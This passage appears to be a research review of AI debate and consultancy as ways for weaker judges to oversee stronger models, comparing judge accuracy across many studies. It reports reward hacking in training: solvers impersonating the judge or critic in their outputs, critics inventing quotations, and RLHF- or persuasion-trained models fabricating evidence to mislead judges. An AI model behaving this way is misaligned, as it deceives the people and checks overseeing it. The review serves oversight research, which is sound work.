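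In debates, the main cause of mistakes was different, with 67% occurring because the debater with the correct answer used the evidence badly. Michael and colleagues found a similar split with human debaters and consultants. In their study, 52% of consultancy errors involved evidence the judge could not extract, while 46% of debate errors involved evidence the correct debater had failed to use. They expect more skilled consultants to make the first problem worse and more skilled debaters to reduce the second, although they acknowledge that the incorrect debater would improve too.

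These error analyses concern human judges, whereas Khan and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more persuasive consultants when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Hidden evidence is a plausible cause of the fall for a model judge too, but the analyses don't establish that. Questioning the consultant may help. When Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds, the model judge's accuracy rose with the number of rounds. The judge believed both correct and incorrect consultants less as the rounds went on, and Khan and colleagues suggest that asking questions made it less deferential.

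*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a stricter remedy, in which the user accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. The checks are meant to cap w no matter how persuasive the model is.

### The objection to assigning wrong answers half the time

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a forum post, argues that researchers should let the model pick its own side instead. Training would reward the model for convincing the judge, and after training, its choice would be the final answer.

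Roger's reasoning covers deceptive models. If the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for the falsehood, even a deceptive model must argue for the truth to earn its reward. If the two cases are equally convincing, a deceptive model could choose the wrong answer every time, while randomly assigning the answer it argues for would leave the judge at 50% accuracy.

Roger saw support for open consultancy in Khan and colleagues' own results, because even after optimisation, consultants were more convincing when they argued for the correct answer. The gap was closing in percentage points, but Roger expected it to grow in log odds, a scale on which the difference between 98% and 99% is larger than the difference between 50% and 51%. A small gap in percentage points can be a large one in odds. For instance, the eight-point gap with best-of-16 consultants could be 99% against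 91%, or odds of 99 to 1 against about 10 to 1. However, the data from Michael and colleagues are evidence against Roger's expectation. The odds that a judge believed the consultant were about 19 times higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones with GPT-4, but about 11 times higher with the more skilled human consultants.

Roger also attributed consultancy's low accuracy mostly to noise in the judge's decisions. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same transcripts several times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by four points for debate but lowered it slightly for consultancy. The judge's mistakes about consultants were therefore not just random errors that repeated judging would average out, although chance could still affect which arguments a consultant produces, and so the judge's accuracy.

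Khan, who led the tournament study, disputed that the truth is more convincing in consultancy. Khan gave the example of two plausible arguments, one that the square root of 3 is rational and one that it is irrational. A non-expert who read only one of them might accept it, whichever one it was. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two and can believe only one.

Another commenter, who had worked on consultancy experiments, defended the even split as a way to measure what a protocol adds. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything, which leaves little room for a protocol to show an improvement. Nobody intended to use consultants this way in practice. Roger accepted that random assignment makes sense for researchers trying to get debate to work, but not as a benchmark for the best way to use an untrusted expert. The issue is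 still open, and *Confirmation bias* (2025), which uses open consultancy as its baseline, cites a critique from the same year that proposes measuring how well a protocol rewards truth-telling over deception.

### When the consultant chooses its answer

Kenton and colleagues tested a form of open consultancy by reusing their ordinary consultancies. They kept those in which the consultant, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had been assigned the same answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a source text, 84% of text questions without one and 71% of questions with images. Judges were about equally convinced whether the answer was right or wrong.

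If p is the share of questions on which the consultant chooses correctly, judge accuracy becomes

accuracy = p × c + (1 − p) × (1 − w).

Suppose that the consultant argues for the correct answer 88% of the time (p = 88%), and the judge believes it 80% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Accuracy is then about 73%. If a more persuasive consultant is believed 95% of the time, accuracy rises to 84%, even though the judge still can't tell right from wrong. For accuracy to fall at this value of p, the rate at which the judge believes a wrong consultant (w) would have to rise more than seven times as much as the rate at which it believes a right one (c). The fall in accuracy in Khan and colleagues' experiment therefore depends heavily on the even split between correct and incorrect answers.

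The accuracy in this example comes entirely from the consultant. Kenton and colleagues worry about what this would mean for training, because a judge that rewards wrong choices as readily as right ones could amplify the consultant's mistakes. Roger, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' own post, was not surprised, and described open consultancy as a way to extract what a model believes, which can't catch cases where the model is mistaken. What Roger wanted to know was whether a consultant trained to be convincing would argue for what it believes or for whatever is easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues had not trained their consultants, so their data could not answer that. (Roger's comments did prompt them to look for bugs, and the plots they corrected in July 2024 show higher accuracy for open consultancy than the originals.)

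The contrast with debate still holds in the narrower sense that an opponent helps the judge notice when a persuasive model is wrong. Kenton and colleagues compared open consultancy, where a model defends the answer it chose, with open debate, where another copy of the model also argues against that answer. Judges caught wrong choices much more often in open debate, but they also rejected more of the right ones. On questions with a source text, where the model rarely chose wrong, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

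Elasky and colleagues found something similar with 2026 models on programming problems and grid puzzles. When a model defended its own solution unopposed, the judge became more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five model pairings, and the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. In the other two pairings, debate was no better than consultancy.

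Neither study varied the consultant's persuasiveness while keeping the same judge, so neither measured how judge accuracy changes with persuasiveness in open consultancy. Accuracy could well rise, since more capable models tend to be both more persuasive and more often right. Even then, the judge could be missing nearly all of the mistakes the consultant still makes.

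## Does the gain survive when the judge can see everything the debaters see?

On QuALITY, a better debater can help the judge just by quoting more useful parts of a story the judge can't read. When the judge and debaters all see only the question, experiments with models from 2024 found little or no gain in accuracy from stronger debaters. Those experiments were small, so they could have missed a modest gain.

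### Early attempts without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried debate on other tasks before they settled on QuALITY. GPT-4 argued both sides of questions from ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of school and college exam questions in many subjects. Another copy of GPT-4 was the judge. On nine of the ten benchmarks, debate was less accurate than the best single-model method, such as answering directly or reasoning step by step. The exception was TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods.

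GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in these benchmarks, so debate could add little. Khan and colleagues therefore turned to GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They report anecdotally that the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case. To test a capability gap, they also had GPT-4 debate with the weaker Claude 2 as judge. Claude 2 did no better on MMLU after reading the debates than when it answered directly. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

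These tests compare debate with an unaided model at a single level of debater strength, so they don't directly measure how judge accuracy changes as debaters get stronger. Accuracy might have been lower with weak debaters and risen to the unaided level with GPT-4.

### Five debaters, with and without a source text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues measured how judge accuracy changes with debater strength. Their five debaters were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-4. Debaters wrote only opening arguments, so neither side could answer the other. The researchers sampled 512 cross-play pairings, equally from each dataset, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They gave each debater an overall rating and separate ratings for arguing the correct and incorrect sides, much as Khan and colleagues had done.

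Only the debaters could read a source text in three of the datasets: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles), and a version of GPQA in which debaters saw an expert's explanation of the correct answer. The other five were closed tasks, with no source text to hide: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ordinary GPQA, PrOntoQA (logic puzzles), and GSM8K (grade-school word problems).

On tasks with a hidden text, judge accuracy rose with the debaters' ratings, and the advantage of arguing for the correct answer seemed to grow slightly. On closed tasks, the ratings were close together, as were the accuracies, and the advantage showed no clear trend. All five debaters still did better when arguing for the correct answer, which was especially easy to defend on closed tasks. Results were similar with Gemini 1.0 Pro as a second, weaker judge, except that Gemma 7B performed closer to the others.

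Kenton and colleagues write in their abstract that stronger debaters increase judge accuracy, though more modestly than in earlier studies. The separate plots show this trend mainly on tasks where a text is hidden from the judge, although the abstract's wording could suggest that it holds on all tasks. Later in the paper, they write more cautiously that the earlier finding may not generalise robustly beyond QuALITY.

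Best-of-4 raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's rating without significantly raising judge accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, because best-of-N is meant to imitate training. But their version was a weaker imitation than the QuALITY tournament's. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked the most persuasive of its own four drafts, whereas the tournament scored each draft using the judge model's probabilities.

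The sample was also small. Three of the five debaters can't process images, so the pairings presumably came from the eight datasets without images, with 64 from each. Five of those datasets are closed tasks, which makes 320 debates. Each debater would have defended the correct answer about 64 times and the incorrect answer as often, so each of those win rates has a standard error of up to six percentage points. That much noise could easily hide a modest trend across five debaters. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, though, because a trend did appear on the tasks with a hidden text, which had only 192 debates.

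A further limitation is that no debater was more capable than the main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three debaters were weaker models, and the other two were also Gemini 1.5 Pro. On closed tasks, the main plot therefore shows how a judge performs when the debaters are no stronger than it is. The runs with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge come closer to the situation that motivates the research, in which the judge is weaker than the debaters, but only the two Gemini 1.5 Pro debaters were clearly stronger than that judge.

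### The same analysis on school mathematics

A month after Kenton and colleagues released their study, Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) repeated the rating analysis on GSM8K in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated 100 wrong answers with supporting proofs and paired them with the correct answers to make two-option questions. Seven models took part in single-round debates: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B, and the 13- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Each model debated every other, for a total of 21 match-ups, and four also served as judges.

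More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. The lack of a capability gap is a less likely explanation here, since two of the judges, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, were far weaker than debaters such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But with 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, which could hide a small gain. The questions were also grade-school problems, so a judge like GPT-4o had little to learn from the debaters.

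Panickssery and colleagues found that the judges disagreed about which debaters were persuasive. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge sided most often with Llama 2 13B. Both GPT judges ranked Llama 2 7B last, but neither Llama judge did. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias in their own data, because both Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest. If ratings partly measure how much a debater writes like the judge, a higher-rated debater doesn't necessarily make better arguments, and there is less reason to expect accuracy to rise with ratings.

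### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from these two years seems to plot judge accuracy against debater strength on closed tasks with current models, but several come close. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B judged claims about Covid and the climate with help from stronger or weaker models. GPT-4o did better with a strong single consultant and worse with a weak one, while accuracy was more stable in debate. That stability is useful because the judge loses less accuracy when its debaters are poor.

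Engels and colleagues found that generally more capable models were not rated higher as debaters on TruthfulQA or PrOntoQA, though the study used only 20 questions from each dataset. Training is another way to vary debater strength. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that a weaker judge's performance stayed stable while models were being trained by debating mathematics problems.

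### A judge that can work out the answer

Khan and colleagues attribute their early failures partly to the judge's ability to ignore the transcript and rely on its own knowledge. Kenton and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their ratings, which is that judges depend more on debaters who have information the judges can't get for themselves.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this would change the plot. Suppose a strong debater beats a weak one 76% of the time, and judge accuracy in self-play is 60% with the weak debater and 76% with the strong one. Now suppose the judge answers 70% of the questions by itself, gets 90% of those right, and decides the rest as before. On the questions the judge answers by itself, each debater wins half the time regardless of skill, once the two have swapped sides.

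| | Judge always relies on the debate | Judge settles 70% of questions alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong debater's win rate against weak | 76% | 58% |
| Rating gap | 200 | 55 |
| Accuracy with weak debater | 60% | 81% |
| Accuracy with strong debater | 76% | 86% |
| Accuracy gained per 100 rating points | 8 points | 9 points |

When the judge relies more on itself, the debaters' ratings move closer together, and so do the accuracies, as Kenton and colleagues found on closed tasks. The slope of accuracy against debater rating hardly changes, but with noisy points over a smaller range, it is hard to distinguish from zero. If this explanation is right, stronger debaters may still help on the questions where the judge needs them.

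A forum experiment supports this view. According to a commenter's summary, its author fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to judge debates between copies of GPT-4o on 500 MMLU questions. This judge was more accurate than GPT-3.5 trained to answer without debates, and its accuracy was higher with higher-rated debaters. Debates gave no such benefit when GPT-4o was the judge, perhaps because a judge gains nothing from learning to rely on debaters no more capable than itself.

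A judge may also pay attention and still fail to follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had picked the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge had made a logical error, often after the correct debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. The mistakes in the 12 from TruthfulQA were more varied, but in six the incorrect debater had exploited an ambiguous question. Poor arguing by the correct debater explained only three of the 24 mistakes, whereas the correct debater's weak use of evidence was the main cause of human judges' mistakes on QuALITY. A stronger correct debater could therefore have prevented few of the 24 mistakes, and a stronger incorrect debater might find more ambiguities to exploit.

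### Wrong answers that nobody can defend

A debater defending a wrong answer can find more material to make it look plausible in a long story than in a mathematics problem. Khan and colleagues found that on datasets such as MMLU, models struggled to construct a convincing proof of the wrong answer and often conceded or admitted to errors they had introduced, and changing the prompt did not stop this. In a small forum experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, some debaters on mathematics and physics questions switched answers halfway through or asked their opponent to help find the right one.

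If the debater arguing for the wrong answer usually concedes, even a mediocre opponent can win with the correct answer, and extra skill adds little. This would fit the large advantage that debaters had on closed tasks when arguing for the correct answer. But frequent concessions should also raise the judge's accuracy well above its unaided level, and Kenton and colleagues found at best a small gain on those tasks. Perhaps debaters mostly conceded on easy questions that the judge would have answered correctly anyway.

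In the forum study on mathematics, Panickssery and colleagues prepared a proof for each wrong answer, which should have made it easier to defend, but they still found no upward trend.

### Too narrow a range of debaters?

The debaters differed enough in general ability that similarity in ability does not explain a flat line. Kenton and colleagues' debaters ranged from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the forum study's ranged from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The debaters' ratings were close together on Kenton and colleagues' closed tasks, but the calculation above shows that a self-reliant judge could cause this by itself.

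Kenton and colleagues lacked a series of increasingly strong debaters that all knew more about the subject than the judge. This may matter more than the overall spread. Using models from 2026, Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. If the same holds for two-sided debate, improving a debater that is still below the judge's level may not improve accuracy, and a plot of mostly such debaters would be flat. The forum study is evidence against this explanation, because it found no gain from more persuasive debaters even though all six were presumably better at mathematics than its Llama 2 7B judge. However, that judge may have been too weak to follow their arguments.

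### How to tell the explanations apart

A decisive experiment would vary the debaters and what the judge can read while keeping the questions and the judge fixed. GPQA would suit this because Kenton and colleagues already have two versions of it, one that gives the debaters an expert explanation and one that doesn't. Comparing those two would not quite isolate the effect of the judge's access, because removing the explanation closes the information gap but also leaves the debaters less informed. A third version, in which the judge reads the explanation too, would isolate it. Some judges might then score too close to 100% to show whether accuracy rises with debater strength, so the experiment would need a judge that still makes mistakes after reading the explanation.

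If judges who can see everything rely on their own reading, their accuracy should again rise with debater strength on questions where the unaided judge is close to undecided. Researchers should choose these questions by the judge's stated confidence before the debate, not by whether it answered them wrongly. A judge that was wrong by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt, whoever is debating.

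Researchers could test the effect of concessions with "helpful-only" models, which have not had the usual training to be honest and harmless. Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues both recommend using such models. If concessions have been hiding the trend, accuracy should fall when the debater with the wrong answer stops conceding, and it should fall most when the opposing debater is too weak to expose the lie. If the range of debaters is the problem, accuracy should stay flat until debaters are as strong as the judge, then rise as they get stronger.

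All of these changes might fail to produce a slope. If so, the most likely obstacle is the one in the PrOntoQA transcripts, where the judge could see the decisive objection but still reasoned its way to the wrong answer.

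## What happens when debaters and consultants are trained to win?

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, yet most experiments use models as their developers released them. Researchers make these models more persuasive by switching to a better one or by keeping the best of several drafts. Training goes further by adjusting the model's weights over many rounds to make arguments like those that persuaded the judge more likely. Several teams have done this since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the protocol. Judges of trained debaters became slightly more accurate in one experiment and much less reliable in another. Judges facing a single trained model usually did worse as its training went on.

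### What best-of-N leaves out

Best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the model already writes. If a trick appears in one of every 10,000 drafts, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is 1 − 0.9999^16, or about 0.16%. Training can still find it, because each time the trick earns a high reward, the model becomes a little more likely to use it again. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, give this as a reason why resampling a model only approximates reinforcement learning.

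Best-of-N also selects separately for each question. Training changes how a model behaves across questions, so it may favour tricks that fool the judge on any question. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) identifies this "universal judge-hacking" as something best-of-N might miss.

The research group Arcadia Alignment still considers best-of-N a low-compute preview of training, reasoning that a protocol that fails under best-of-N will probably fail under training too. The group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write solutions to programming problems and kept the ones a weaker judge rated highest. As the judge's ratings rose, accuracy fell. Adding a critic prevented the fall, but selecting the critic's most damaging critiques as well made almost no further difference.

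### Anthropic's first attempt

In 2023, Radhakrishnan published a progress update on debate training at Anthropic. The debaters started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2 and argued over two-option QuALITY questions. Each wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The judge scored each answer, and the difference between the scores was the winner's reward and the loser's penalty.

Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N raised them further. But on 500 questions that Radhakrishnan kept out of training, judge accuracy was not strongly related to debater ratings. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% when Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers.

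Radhakrishnan thought the flat line probably reflected the limited ability of the models of the time. The judge scored 67% on these questions unaided, and before the judge itself was trained, the debates added only about six points. With so small a gain, better debaters could easily have made no visible difference.

### Self-play training on QuALITY

A year later, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael did find that judge accuracy rose with debater strength. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on about 1,600 transcripts with human judges' verdicts. Before fine-tuning, it was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time, even though the consultants had not yet been trained to persuade. Fine-tuning made it better calibrated and harder to persuade.

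The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small open model first trained to imitate debate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then debated copies of itself over two turns. At each turn, one of the two debaters wrote two alternative speeches, so each debate branched into four transcripts. The score for each closing speech was the judge's confidence in that debater's answer, and the score for each opening speech was the average confidence across the two transcripts that followed from it.

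Arnesen and colleagues used these scores in a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one speech was better. The variant also takes into account how much better it was. If the judge's confidence is C1 after one speech and C2 after the other, training pushes the model towards preferring the first with probability

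1 / (1 + e^(−7(C1 − C2))).

The target is about 80% when the confidences are 80% and 60%, but about 53% when they are 62% and 60%, so the model learns little from near-ties. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Consultants went through similar training, but their reward was the judge's confidence when nobody argued the other side.

Arnesen and colleagues tested checkpoints from the final round of training on 433 QuALITY questions. The debater's win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% at the start to 67% at the end, and the final version beat the starting version on 82.5% of questions. They counted a win when the judge's confidence, averaged over both sides of a question, was above 50%. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points. The consultant's win rate rose from 36% to 50%, but judge accuracy did not clearly change.

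The table shows averages over all the checkpoints. Single consultancy is the ordinary kind. Ensembled consultancy averages the judge's confidence over two single consultancies, one for each answer. Double consultancy shows the judge both cases together. "Easier" questions are the 66% that the starting debate model would have answered correctly.

| Protocol | Judge accuracy | Easier questions | Harder questions | Change with training |
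|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% | Up 4 points |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% | No clear trend |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% | No clear trend |
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% | No clear trend |

In debate, judges' accuracy rose with debater skill on both easier and harder questions. The gain on harder questions is encouraging because that is where judges most need help.

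Consultancy accuracy stayed flat with training, whereas Khan and colleagues found that it fell with best-of-N. The more sceptical judge is a likely reason for the difference. Suppose accuracy was 68% both before and after training. The consultancy formulas then imply that the judge at first believed 54% of consultants defending the correct answer and 18% of those defending the incorrect one. After training, it believed 68% and 32%. Both figures rose by 14 points, so the accuracy gained with correct consultants was lost with incorrect ones. Khan and colleagues' judge sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, which left correct consultants almost no room to gain.

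Training also changed what the models wrote. The final debater quoted 96% more words from the story than the starting version. The final consultant quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, assess the same models. Its ratings of the debaters' relative persuasiveness had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

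The extra quotation may explain why accuracy rose here but not in Radhakrishnan's experiment, where the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training. If so, the gain depends on the judge being unable to read the story. Rebuttal seems to have helped little, since judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply. Debate's two-point lead over double consultancy doesn't show that rebuttal helps either, because the models in double consultancy had trained without an opponent. Arnesen and colleagues think an opponent may matter mostly during training, when an unsupported claim looks weak beside a well-supported one.

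### Training against a judge that can see the whole problem

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a team at Google DeepMind tested debate training without a hidden text. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model rather than a person scores the outputs. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task well.

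The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon overtook it.

Nobody assigned answers. One copy of the model, the solver, wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. The team compared three formats:

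- **One speech:** the judge sees only the solution.
- **Two speeches:** another copy of the model, the critic, argues against the solution.
- **Three speeches:** the solver also replies to the critic.

The judge voted eight times on each transcript. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in one comparison run, where they trained a solver directly on those answers.

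The one-speech format is essentially open consultancy with training added, which Roger had wanted to see tested. The judge's approval kept rising, while the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver began inserting comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in nearly all solutions when it was 60% complete. Over training, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

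To track the judge's reliability, the DeepMind team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP and FN be the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 70 of the right ones and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 75%, but its MCC is only 0.19 because it accepts wrong solutions almost as readily as right ones.

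The judge's MCC declined steadily during training with one speech but stayed stable for much longer with two. With two speeches, the solver's accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 72.6% with one speech and 77.3% when the solver was trained on correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of that gap, raising the peak to 74.7% with two speeches. This two-point gain is modest, and the team consider it less important than the stability. Without an answer key, developers would not know when accuracy had passed its peak.

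Training the critic alongside the solver seems to have mattered, because in preliminary runs with a fixed critic, debate did no better than the one-speech format. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that optimising the critic added little. The models and tasks were different, but the results may also differ because a solver in training gradually learns to get past a fixed critic, which best-of-N would not show.

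Another experiment supports the worry about tricks that work on any question. When the team trained the solver on only a fifth of the problems, its skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than its skill at mathematics did. The team suggests that a judge's weaknesses vary little between problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them because it was rewarded only for votes against the solver. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also complained about the wording of problems. The results depended on limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate, and the solver's accuracy collapsed, according to the DeepMind researchers' summary. The limit may also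 prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly.

### Can an extra rebuttal make up for a weaker judge?

The DeepMind team then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. They expected this weaker judge to depend more on the debaters and therefore gain more from extra speeches.

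The judge's MCC declined least with three speeches, more with two, and most with one. The solver's accuracy was also best with three speeches, then two, then one. With three speeches and the weakened judge, the solver became almost as accurate as it had with two speeches and the normal judge. The judge's MCC also declined at a similar rate in those two conditions, although it started lower with the weakened judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, the third speech made no difference, presumably because two speeches already kept that judge reliable.

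The rebuttal helped, but it didn't make the debate more honest. Facing the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver answered with bold type, capital letters and accusations. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it did in debates with two speeches. Letting the solver answer the critic's bluffs may have made them succeed less often, but the team doesn't establish why the rebuttal helped.

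This was also a mild test of the idea that true answers are easier to defend. When the team told the solver to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to roughly the usual peak. They think the solver found it easier to win by ignoring the instruction and solving the problem. Prompting is a weak way to make a model dishonest, and a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might not change so easily.

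### A critic that defeats the judge

Wells and colleagues used a similar design, but their judge did much worse. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on harder problems from the MATH mathematics benchmark, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. In the longer of their two debate formats, the solver proposed a solution, the critic attacked it, the solver replied, and the critic spoke last.

The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and ended above that of a solver trained without a critic. But after the first 50 steps, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer format, it first agreed with the solver, then attacked the solution in its last speech, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge also became less accurate,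 but more slowly.

The solver could keep improving because its reward depended on how its solutions compared with others it wrote for the same problem. Even a judge that rejects most solutions may reject correct ones slightly less often, and that difference is enough to move the solver toward correct solutions. If the judge eventually rejected every solution, the solver would have no differences to learn from.

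These results come from one training run per condition, and Wells and colleagues say they put more effort into the debate prompts than into those for the solver without a critic. The DeepMind team also note that the Qwen model was already close to the limit of what the benchmark could measure. Still, both teams saw critics exploit the judge when the rules were loose enough to allow it.

### Human evaluators and models trained on human approval

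In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training a model without an opponent affects human judges. They trained one model to answer QuALITY questions and another to write programs. For QuALITY, the reward came from a model that imitated human ratings, either of arguments about QuALITY or of general chatbot answers. For programming, the model was rewarded when its solution passed two simple tests, because human evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests.

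The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language. The readers could consult the story and had three minutes per question, while the students could run the code and had ten minutes. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the table, judge accuracy is 100% minus the published error rate.

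| Task and reward | Judge accuracy before training | After | Wrong outputs accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, ratings of QuALITY arguments | 57.1% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general chatbot ratings | 59.2% | 51.8% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 68.7% | 54.3% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. The trained model defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more believable evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

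Researchers dispute how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that that paper's training code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, so the model lacked the text it needed to answer most questions. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering, reward and accuracy rose together.

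That replication covered one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. It also doesn't show that the missing text caused the original result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the stories again but kept the newer model and the reasoning, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The original team replied that cutting long texts is common in practice and that they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate evaluators with little time.

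The human measurements still show that training a model on approval can make its judges much less accurate. But much of the effect in the two QuALITY rows probably arose because the model had little to gain from looking for the right answer. This criticism applies less to the programming result, since the code cut off only about 30% of the problem descriptions.

### Rewarding persuasion alone

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models only to persuade. The models played the prosecutor in criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, with a fixed list of evidence for each case. No one spoke for the defence. Another model played a juror, who stated a probability of conviction after each of three speeches. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for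 correct formatting.

A stubborn juror started with a 10% probability of guilt. The smaller of the two main models raised this by 49 points before training and by 86 points after, to about 96% on average. Wei and colleagues did not measure whether the juror reached the right verdict, but a juror who is almost certain of guilt in nearly every case can hardly be telling strong cases from weak ones.

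Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six, and the number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than 25%. These strategies include misrepresenting evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind. Fabrication was more common when the juror was stubborn, so a sceptical judge may give a lone advocate more reason to cheat. The behaviour also spread to two tasks outside the training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

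Some honest strategies, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from dishonest ones. When Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each misaligned strategy, the models used these strategies less than half as often but gained much less persuasive power. Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims hardly helped, even though they became almost perfect at recognising them.

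### Does training change the slopes?

In debates about a text the judge can't see, judge accuracy still seems to rise with debater strength when debaters are trained to win, but no more steeply than without training. The evidence is one experiment with a small model, in which a large gain in win rate raised judge accuracy by four points. The earlier experiment at Anthropic found no clear trend in either direction.

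When the judge can see the whole problem, no published training run shows judges becoming more reliable as debaters improve. In the best result, from the DeepMind team, reliability held roughly steady, but only with a limit on the critic's length. Wells and colleagues found that the judge clearly got worse as the critic got better at winning. In experiments with models that weren't trained to win, judge accuracy had changed little or not at all with debater strength on such tasks, so training appears to add a risk that those experiments could not reveal.

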